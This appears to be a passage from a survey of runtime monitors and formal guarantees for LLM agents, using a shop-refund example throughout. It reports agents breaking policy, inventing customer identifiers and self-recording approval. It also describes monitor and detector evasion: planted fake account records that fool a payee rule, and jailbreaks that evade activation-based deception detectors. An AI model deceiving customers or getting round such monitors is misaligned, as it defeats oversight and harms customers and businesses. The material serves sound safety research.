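The three-state monitor only has to detect that some check succeeded and that some refund is about to happen. A rule allowing one refund per order also requires order numbers, and a rule requiring a manager's approval within the last 24 hours requires a clock. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, which can express both kinds of rule. In one example, a monitor allows a data export if the consent for it is 12 hours old and reports a violation if the consent is 48 hours old.

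A richer logic doesn't help if the monitor can't see the relevant facts. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict. Ferrando shows that an exact monitor is possible only if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor that receives each of the shop's refunds only as "refund" cannot distinguish two refunds on one order, which are forbidden, from refunds on two different orders, which are allowed. It could block the second refund in both cases, which is safe but denies some customers legitimate refunds.

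Filtering can also change what a rule means. Suppose a rule requires an approval among the last six events. If the developer removes order lookups from the monitor's view to save time, an old approval may move back into the last six.

Ferrando proposes checking the same agent with several monitors that use different logics. In his example, an agent repairs a company's computers and sends a report outside the company. A temporal monitor requires an approval and a recent backup before the repair, while an ordinary program checks the report's destination and contents. The system translates each monitor's verdict into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error", and a separate policy combines the verdicts. A developer can replace one monitor without rewriting the rest, as long as the new one gives equivalent verdicts and doesn't, for instance, time out more often.

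### AgentSpec and Agent-C

AgentSpec, a 2025 system, uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and an action to take if the conditions hold. The shop's first rule could run on each call to `refund`, check whether an identity check has succeeded, and block the call if none has. Such rules are easy to read and take milliseconds to evaluate. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, and eliminated hazardous actions by agents in physical settings.

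Kamath and colleagues argue that rules of this kind can't refer to information held inside the tools, such as how a customer originally paid. Their own system, Agent-C, has a language for such rules and checks a tool call while the LLM is still producing it:

1. The LLM generates a tool's name and then its arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards it and the LLM generates another.
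2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into one logical formula. An SMT solver then determines whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the LLM tries again.
5. If the LLM runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation, and no forbidden call runs.

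Step 1 needs the LLM's token probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide enough of these, so with those models Agent-C waits for a complete call and requests a new one if the call is forbidden. The guarantee is the same, but the retries take more computation. With the open model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42% of retail tasks when Agent-C could discard part of a call and 37% when it had to request a whole new one.

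Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, an LLM that checks each call against a policy written in English. They used the ordinary τ-bench tasks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent.

| Guardrail | Retail: followed the policy | Retail: followed it and completed the task | Airline: followed the policy | Airline: followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
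| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C did clearly better on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the agent completed slightly more with AgentSpec, but it broke the policy in about a fifth of those conversations, for example by getting around restrictions on cancelling flights. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's designers might have written rules that covered more of the policy. Across ordinary tasks, conversations took 44% longer with Agent-C than without a guardrail.

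### What Agent-C's 100% means

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance, the share of conversations that follow the policy, from 83.7% to 100%. The conformance figures pool the ordinary tasks with 34 others in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. They also report that utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Reported separately, utility rose from 71.0% to 73.6% for retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% for airlines. Weighting these results by the number of tasks gives a smaller overall rise, from about 61% to 64%.

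Restricting an agent can raise its utility score for at least two reasons. First, the agent tries again after a refusal, and the new call may be the one the task needed. Second, utility counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy. An agent that finished a task by breaking a rule already got no credit for it, so blocking the violation can't lower its score on that task, and steering it to a permitted route, as Agent-C may do, can raise it.

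The 100% applies to the formulas that Kamath and colleagues wrote, which can differ from the English policy, as their identity and gift-card rules did. Under their soundness theorem, if a trace satisfies the formulas and Agent-C releases another call, the trace can still satisfy them afterwards. They also assume that nothing else changes the tools' data while Agent-C is checking it.

The formulas can miss some violations, such as a change made without the customer's approval. The policy requires explicit approval before some changes, but customers give it in ordinary messages, which aren't tool calls. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed` that records the approval in the trace. If the LLM can call this tool without asking the customer, it can satisfy the formula without getting approval. A safer design would record approval only when the customer presses a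 button that the LLM can't press.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent meets every "eventually" rule. If the LLM tries to finish while a required call is still missing, Agent-C ends the run with an error. This matches Schneider's result, since the system can detect the missing action but can't make the LLM take it.

Still, the theorem gives much more assurance than the test results alone. None of the 34 hostile customers caused harm while Agent-C was running. By the earlier formula for clean records, that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 8%, even if the attackers never adapted. The theorem rules out any harm that the specification's formulas forbid, however the customer words the request.

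### Testing monitors on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work across different agents. They wrote five rules, each requiring some form of approval before a risky action such as deleting something, moving money or sending data outside. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a set of 483 attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence.

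The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of GPT-4o's 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). False alarms were most common in banking, where the rules flagged 79% of harmless runs, because users often want to move money. A bank could use these rules to select conversations for a person to review, but couldn't block every call they flag.

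This is partly due to the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so none of the 6,899 replayed runs contains an approval. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, which a list of risky tool names would do just as well. None of the recordings has timestamps either, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about elapsed time. By contrast, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, but those recordings don't contain labelled attacks.

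More specific rules did better. One allowed a payment only to somebody who had already appeared in the account's records:

□(transfer(p) → ◆known(p))

for every payee p, where ◆ means "at some earlier point". This reduced false alarms on banking runs from 44% to 24%, compared with flagging every transfer, while detection fell only from 79% to 70%.

But an attacker could exploit this rule. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to the text the agent reads, formatted to look like an entry in the account's records, with the attacker as the payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a name only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines then had no effect, and the changes to the rule didn't increase false alarms or reduce detection. An attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup could still get past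 the monitor.

ContrAgent's results on the same benchmark look much better, but its contracts used AgentDojo's own answers to determine which recipients were legitimate for each task, and a real assistant wouldn't have those answers. In replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 LLMs, the contracts reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of ordinary tasks. A second version reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, using rules learned from the same attacks it was tested on.

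The two systems differ even more on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records. The five general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records, while ContrAgent flagged 87% using rules written from R-Judge's own list of risks. A monitor's benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how closely its rules are tailored to that benchmark.

As with the Cedar replay, none of these results shows what a live agent would do after a refusal.

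### Checking finished traces

Checking a finished trace can't prevent harm, but it can determine whether the agent followed rules that require something to happen eventually. ContrAgent can apply the same contracts to finished traces. FormalJudge, a system from 2026, also checks finished traces. An LLM breaks a requirement down into small factual questions about the trace, and a solver checks whether the answers satisfy the requirement. The solver is exact, but the verdict can still be wrong if the LLM gets a fact wrong.

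Such checks can reveal rule violations that ordinary scores leave out. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 got the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, it did not do this on any task without breaking at least one rule. In 97% to 99% of its successful traces, however, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A shop might not mind that, so a count of violations is hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agent broke.

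### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what happens to a task when a checker keeps refusing the agent's actions. They measured the safe success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the right outcome without any violation:

SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

Here successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke the policy at any point. This is close to what Kamath and colleagues call utility.

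The agents used GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, two fairly small open models, in 2,970 τ-bench conversations. In the strictest set-up, the same LLM planned each step, proposed an action, and then checked it against the policy. This checking blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. The agents also used two to three times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title. The paper describes the 94% once as a share of actions and once as a share of conversations, so the figure may overstate how well the checking worked. If it is a share of conversations, a conversation with ten forbidden actions might count as a success even if the checker blocked only one.

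Sah and colleagues found that most of the unsafe successes came from invented customer identifiers. In the shop, an agent might make up a customer number and carry on as if it had checked who was asking. The agents also recovered poorly from refusals. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks, and the rate was close to zero in the harder retail conversations.

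After three attempts at an action, Sah and colleagues' system ran the last proposal even if the checker had rejected it. They did this to keep conversations moving, and they counted any resulting violation. So the study didn't test a monitor of the kind described above, which never releases a forbidden call.

Agent-C's results were very different. Using Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than either of those Sah and colleagues used, its agents completed 42% of retail tasks and 39% of airline tasks while following the formulas. Agent-C's rule for viewing orders, described earlier, would stop an agent from using an invented identifier. However, the two studies differed in the LLMs that played the customer, the limits on conversation length and the definitions of a violation, so the gap can't be attributed to the monitor alone.

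ContrAgent's test on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark, is a better comparison because it used the same agent, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, throughout.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The LLM judge and ContrAgent blocked the same share of forbidden tasks, but the judge also blocked most of the permitted ones. This suggests that most of the drop in success on permitted tasks comes from mistaken refusals rather than from enforcement itself. The gap widened as the rules became more complicated. On tasks with ten or more constraints, success on permitted tasks fell to 18% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 77% or above with ContrAgent.

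SOPBench supplies its procedures as a structured set of constraints, so ContrAgent's developers could translate them into contracts without interpreting an ambiguous manual. Most organizations wouldn't have this advantage.

In their review, Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most significant finding about enforcement, but they rate its certainty as Very Low because it rests on one unreplicated study. Very Low is the lowest rating in GRADE, a system from medicine, and means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Of the field's nine main claims, they rate seven as Very Low, two as Moderate and none as High.

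### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services released a preview of Greenlight, which combines many of these steps. It drafts rules from a company's documents and its logs of tool calls, looks for conflicts between the rules, and shows which recorded calls a rule would have blocked. Once somebody approves a rule, Greenlight enforces it outside the agent.

This design is sensible because it enforces the rules where the LLM can't override them, and because a manager can learn more from a list of blocked calls than from a formula. If a draft rule would have blocked forty ordinary refunds last month, the manager will probably notice that something is wrong.

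The list is less useful for finding rules that are too weak. If no recorded customer has tried several email addresses until one worked, the logs won't show that a rule against this is missing. Rules drafted from logs may also repeat the agent's recurring mistakes, as mined automata can. A busy manager might even loosen a correct rule after seeing that it would have blocked many past refunds.

A list of features doesn't show how often the drafted rules match what a company wants, or how many tasks an agent still completes under them. Independent testers could measure both by giving Greenlight a written policy, having experts label held-out traces, and then running live agents with customers who adapt to Greenlight's refusals.

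## Probabilistic guarantees and proofs about the model itself

The harness can refuse an early refund, but it cannot check whether an email is truthful, or whether a customer would be better off with a replacement when the rules also permit a refund. These outcomes depend on the LLM. The shop can estimate how often the LLM gets them wrong from a probabilistic model of its behaviour or from a large sample of runs. It could also try to prove something about the network's weights, which is much more ambitious.

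### A Markov chain for false emails

A Markov chain has fixed probabilities of moving between states, which depend only on the current state. Suppose the shop's staff read a sample of conversations, mark each email as true or false, and estimate these probabilities for each step:

| Current state | Next: working | Next: true email | Next: false email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.300 | 0.698 | 0.002 |
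| True email | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False email | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two email states lead only to themselves because the conversation ends there. Let p be the probability that a conversation in the "working" state ends with a false email. Either the next step is a false email, or the agent keeps working and faces the same odds again, so

p = 0.002 + 0.3p

This gives p = 0.002/0.7, or about 0.0029, which is one conversation in 350.

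Probabilistic temporal logic can state a limit on this number:

P≤0.003 [◇ false]

The formula means that the probability of eventually reaching the "false email" state is at most 0.003. It holds in this chain, but it would fail with a limit of 0.002.

An average like this can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose a payment fails in 5% of conversations, and the agent sends a false email in 5% of those but in only 0.04% of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.29%, so the chain gives that as the risk even when a payment has just failed and the real risk is 5%. Adding a "payment failed" state would fix this, but someone would have to think of it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ATLAS partly to find such hidden states automatically, from differences in what happens next.

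### Warnings before a violation

The monitors described so far act when a call would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates whether a run is likely to break a rule later.

In one ProbGuard example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state in the chain records three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs. When the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next state in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. ProbGuard can add one to the count of every possible transition so that unseen ones don't get a probability of zero. With 184 observations and four possible next states, an unseen transition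 would get 1/188, or about 0.5%.

While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the prompt so that the LLM can reconsider. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
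|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, from 40.63% of runs to 14.07%. They also reduced the number of completed tasks by about a fifth. Without the monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so every run was apparently one or the other. With the warnings, about 38% of runs seem to have been neither. The LLM can ignore a warning, so warnings can't enforce a rule.

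Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and doesn't use an LLM. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no alarms in safe scenarios, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms didn't distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

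Each chain came from only 30 runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the household probabilities are within 0.1 of the truth. Their tests therefore show that the monitor can be useful, but not that its probabilities are accurate. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

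*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from the random results of those choices. For example, the refund agent chooses to call `refund`, and the payment system then succeeds with some probability. The model checker Storm can calculate the highest probability of reaching a given state across all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

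This maximum is a useful worst case for a bad state, but it is too optimistic for a good one because it assumes the agent always makes the best choice. Koohestani suggests using it to predict whether a code-repair agent will succeed. But in his example, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time, and the maximum doesn't take those frequencies into account. AgentGuard is a proof of concept whose states a developer must define by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its effect on safety.

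### Combining uncertain judgements

A monitor can also use probabilities for facts that ordinary code can't determine. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that one contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the other does. A monitor that treats anything below 50% as "no" would let both through.

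Suppose one message has a 45% chance of being confidential and another has a 25% chance. If the two events are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If they never occur together, it is 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid assuming independence by using the highest probability consistent with the individual estimates, which here is 70%. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it.

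The shop could treat doubtful sentences in an email the same way. The result would still depend on the classifier's error rates, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume an attacker can't change. That assumption would be risky if the email quoted the customer's own words.

### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, a tester runs the system many times, checks a temporal formula on each trace, and estimates the probability that the formula holds from the share of traces that satisfy it. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, point out that the method requires only a system that the tester can run. The tester therefore doesn't need to build a Markov chain or see the LLM's weights.

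Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share in N independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the formula in PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a manual page for a widely used model checker:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so N is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,450 runs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the LLM or the length of the conversation.

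An error of one percentage point is large for a rare failure, though. If 0.3% of the emails in the sample are false, the true rate could be 1.3%. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. The 3/n bound, which applies when no run has failed, needs far fewer.

Testers can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Legay and Delahaye describe a sequential test for this by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a false-email rate of 0.1% from a rate of 1%, with about a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test tracks the ratio of the results' probability under the 1% rate to their probability under the 0.1% rate. Each clean conversation multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.999, and each false email multiplies it by 10. The shop accepts the lower rate when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it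 when the ratio reaches 19. So 326 clean conversations in a row are enough to accept the lower rate, and two false emails in the first 185 conversations are enough to reject it.

The samples have to be whole conversations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier context, so a thousand steps from one conversation aren't a thousand independent samples.

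Running an LLM thousands of times is slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation of many simple agents, then gave one of them an LLM. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the LLM and 8,917 seconds with it. At that speed, 18,450 runs one after another would take about three months. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation.

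Comparing permitted actions can also take many runs. The shop may want to know whether refunds or replacements satisfy customers more often. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested how many runs a Hoeffding bound needs to identify the best of three actions. When the best action's success rate was 40 percentage points ahead, the bound identified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When the lead was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action.

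### When a probabilistic guarantee lapses

Like the 3/n bound, these guarantees all assume that future conversations come from the same distribution as the sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies LLMs that judge other models' outputs. The certificate stops applying if the model that writes the outputs, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts changes. If the sample includes attacks, the certificate covers attacks only of those kinds and at that frequency.

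*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that a judge misses, but the bound doesn't cover attackers who adapt. PRISM's manual describes a related limit for Markov decision processes, where the model assigns no probabilities to the choices. PRISM can sample such a model only by making every choice uniformly at random, but an attacker doesn't choose at random.

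A lack of bad examples also limits what the shop can guarantee. Suppose it blocks emails that a classifier scores above a cut-off for falsehood, and sets the cut-off using 99 emails that people labelled false. A new false email from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of scoring lower than all the others. To guarantee a miss rate below 1%, the shop would have to block every email. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives this limit as about 1/(n + 1) for n labelled violations, and adds that changes during a single run can also invalidate the guarantee.

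The risk from repeated attempts also depends on whether an attacker keeps any progress after a refusal. Suppose a fraud requires four concessions from the agent in order, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker has 100 attempts. If every refusal sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing the fraud is about one in 10 billion. If the attacker keeps each concession, the chance is about one in 250,000.

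*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the risk that remains when every attempt in a test fails. In one example, a dangerous task has four steps, and all ten attempts at each step fail. If each failure erases all progress, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If progress is kept, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test provides no evidence for this assumption, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could make it false.

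### Bounds for a single prompt

An analyst with access to an LLM's token probabilities can make claims about the model that don't depend on sampling. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues fix one prompt and treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026).

The full tree is far too large to explore, since with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^250 replies of 50 tokens. But exploring part of it can still put bounds on the chance of a false email. If the analyst finds false emails with a total probability of 0.001 and true ones with a total probability of 0.6, then that chance is between 0.001 and 0.4.

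Nazeri and colleagues focus on the lower bound, which can prove that an LLM is harmful to at least a certain degree but not that it is safe. To find harmful replies faster, they look for a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones, and steer the search along it. If the direction is wrong, the search may find fewer harmful replies, but the bound remains valid because the probabilities come from the unmodified LLM.

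### Pushing bounds through a network

A proof about a single prompt doesn't cover other prompts. To cover a range of inputs, a verifier can start with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculate limits for every number in each layer in turn, through to the output.

Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes

a = 2x, b = x + 1, output = a − b

The output is x − 1, so it is never above 0. But the verifier computes that a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 1 and 2, which only bounds the output between −2 and 1. It can't prove that the output is never above 0 because it allows a = 2 and b = 1 together, even though a = 2 requires x = 1 and b = 1 requires x = 0.

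Better verifiers bound each number by straight-line functions of the input, which gives the exact answer here. Real networks also contain steps whose graphs aren't straight lines, such as the common ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Enclosing ReLU's bent graph between straight lines leaves a gap, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer. Considering negative and positive inputs separately removes a gap, but doing this for n ReLU steps can produce 2^n cases. Koohestani notes that exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

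Attention, the part of an LLM that determines how much each token draws on others, makes the bounds looser still. It multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. If x is between −1 and 1, x times x is never negative, but multiplying the two ranges gives −1 to 1. Attention also takes the exponential of each score, so a score that is uncertain by 3 in either direction produces a value that varies by a factor of about 400. The verifier may then be unable to rule out that a token gets almost all the attention or almost none.

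Proofs of this kind have worked well for small networks with clearly defined inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The inputs were quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers could write down what the output should be.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers has since included much larger networks. One is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the property to be proved concerns only small changes to particular images. The competition's vision transformers, which use attention as LLMs do, have had fewer than 100,000 parameters. DeepT, a 2021 verifier, proved that small transformers would classify certain passages of text the same way no matter which synonyms replaced their words.

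Qwen3-8B, a small LLM by current standards, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16. It also generates replies one token at a time, so a proof about a conversation would have to cover many passes through the network and every reply that might precede each pass. No published proof of this kind appears to exist for an LLM agent. Dantas and colleagues excluded neural network verification from their review unless it applied to agents' plans, and rejected three studies for this reason.

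### Explanations that shorten a proof

Bound propagation treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what calculation the weights perform, and a good explanation could make a proof shorter.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all. The networks mostly work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whichever number gets the most attention. A proof can therefore cover these two steps for individual numbers and pairs of numbers instead of every combination of four.

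The study tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally needed a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. A proof has to assume that these small leftovers combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting errors grow through the calculation.

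Wilson Wu and colleagues later used the same approach on one-hidden-layer networks that had learned a mathematical operation on rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress, but the networks are tiny and the task has an exactly defined right answer, neither of which is true of an LLM that writes emails.

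### Heuristic arguments and rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has proposed dropping the worst-case assumption. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe heuristic arguments, which treat unexplained quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to.

The difference between a proof and a heuristic argument can be large. Suppose a network's output includes 10,000 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total of 100, in case they all have the same sign. A heuristic argument can assume the signs are independent, in which case the total is typically about 1. But the terms might be related in a way nobody has noticed, so a heuristic argument can be wrong even if every step follows the rules.

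One use for such arguments would be to estimate the probability of behaviour that is too rare to observe. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about four billion random inputs.

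They compared two kinds of estimate that need far fewer runs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the bias this search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal numbers and uses it to estimate the rare cases. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the behaviour, which may be impossible if an LLM misbehaves only on seeing something like a secret password. Extrapolation interested them because it doesn't need such an input. As Nazeri and colleagues point out, neither estimate comes with a guarantee.

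The research is still at an early stage. In January 2026, the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as a challenge for people who want to explain networks fully. The networks only do simple tasks with lists of numbers, but some had no full explanation.

### No formula for deception

Faster computers would help with everything in the last three subsections, but not with deciding what to prove. Even if a computer could calculate the probability of every possible email, somebody would still have to determine which emails deceive the customer.

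Nazeri and colleagues can't list every harmful reply in advance, so they rely on an "oracle" that labels each reply, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They therefore bound the probability that the oracle labels a reply harmful. They also assume that a harmful reply stays harmful however it continues. This assumption works for instructions to hurt someone, but not for false statements, which the next sentence may correct.

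Deception is harder to define than falsehood because it also depends on what the speaker believes and intends. An agent's email saying "Your refund is on its way" might be true, a mistake because the agent misread the payment system's reply, or a lie to get rid of the customer. The email's tokens are the same in each case, so no formula over them can separate the three. The rest of the trace helps, but it doesn't settle what the LLM "believed" when it wrote the sentence.

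Interpretability might settle this if beliefs and intentions correspond to recognizable patterns in the activations. Suppose a direction d measures deceptive intent. With a the activations at each step and c a cut-off, the shop could then require

□(d · a ≤ c)

A monitor could check this precise formula at every token, and a verifier might one day prove it. There is some evidence that such directions exist. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained simple detectors of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B, using contrasting examples of honest and deceptive answers, and tested them on other situations, such as one in which the model hides insider trading. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the best detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

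Those results are good enough to make a detector useful, although a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would still get about 100 false alarms. Using the detector as a definition of deception is much harder to justify. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive. A model told to play a liar may not be deceiving anybody, and a detector trained on such examples might respond to role-play or to a tense plot. Measuring the detector's accuracy more precisely wouldn't solve this, because the labels are in doubt.

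A formula over activations can also fail when inputs or training are optimized against it. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would jailbreak an LLM and also evade detectors that read its activations. They could often reduce the share of harmful cases that a detector caught from 100% to zero, while the jailbreak still worked 90% of the time. Training an LLM until it satisfies the formula might have the same effect, because the LLM could learn to deceive without its activations moving along d. The proof would then be valid even though the emails could still be lies.

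Supporters of interpretability could reply that these detectors are crude, and that a full account of how an LLM represents its beliefs would be much harder to fool. They may be right, but even a full account wouldn't settle whether the earlier email, which was accurate but omitted that the customer was owed more, was deceptive. People disagree about such cases even when the writer is human and explains their thinking in full. The shop would have to decide what counts as deception before anyone could look for it in the weights.

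## What a proof assumes about the world, and how proofs and tests combine

Suppose a thief opens an account at the shop in her own name and buys a £40 kettle with a stolen card. She passes the identity check, returns the kettle and asks for the refund on a gift card, which this shop allows. The agent pays the right amount once and sends an accurate email. A month later the card's owner notices the charge, and his bank takes the £40 back from the shop. The shop has the kettle back, but it has paid out £80 after receiving £40.

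All four of the shop's rules held, as they did when the customer lied about her broken kettle. The refund was harmful because the card belonged to somebody else, which the trace doesn't record. To prove anything about theft, a verifier needs a mathematical description of thieves, card owners and banks as well as of the harness.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such descriptions for AI systems in general. The paper points out that without one, a verifier can check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs but not what happens as a result. In the proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an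 upper limit on the probability of harm.

For the gift-card fraud, the world model might contain just two numbers: 0.5% of gift-card refund requests involve a stolen card, and owners report 90% of such thefts within 30 days of the purchase. The specification might require that a thief get paid in at most one request in 1,000. Suppose the harness holds every gift-card refund until 30 days after the purchase and cancels it if the owner has reported a theft. A thief then gets paid in 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, so the specification holds.

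The proof is a single multiplication, and all the uncertainty is in the two numbers being multiplied. Thieves who learned about the wait would look for cards whose owners rarely read their statements, which would lower the 90% figure.

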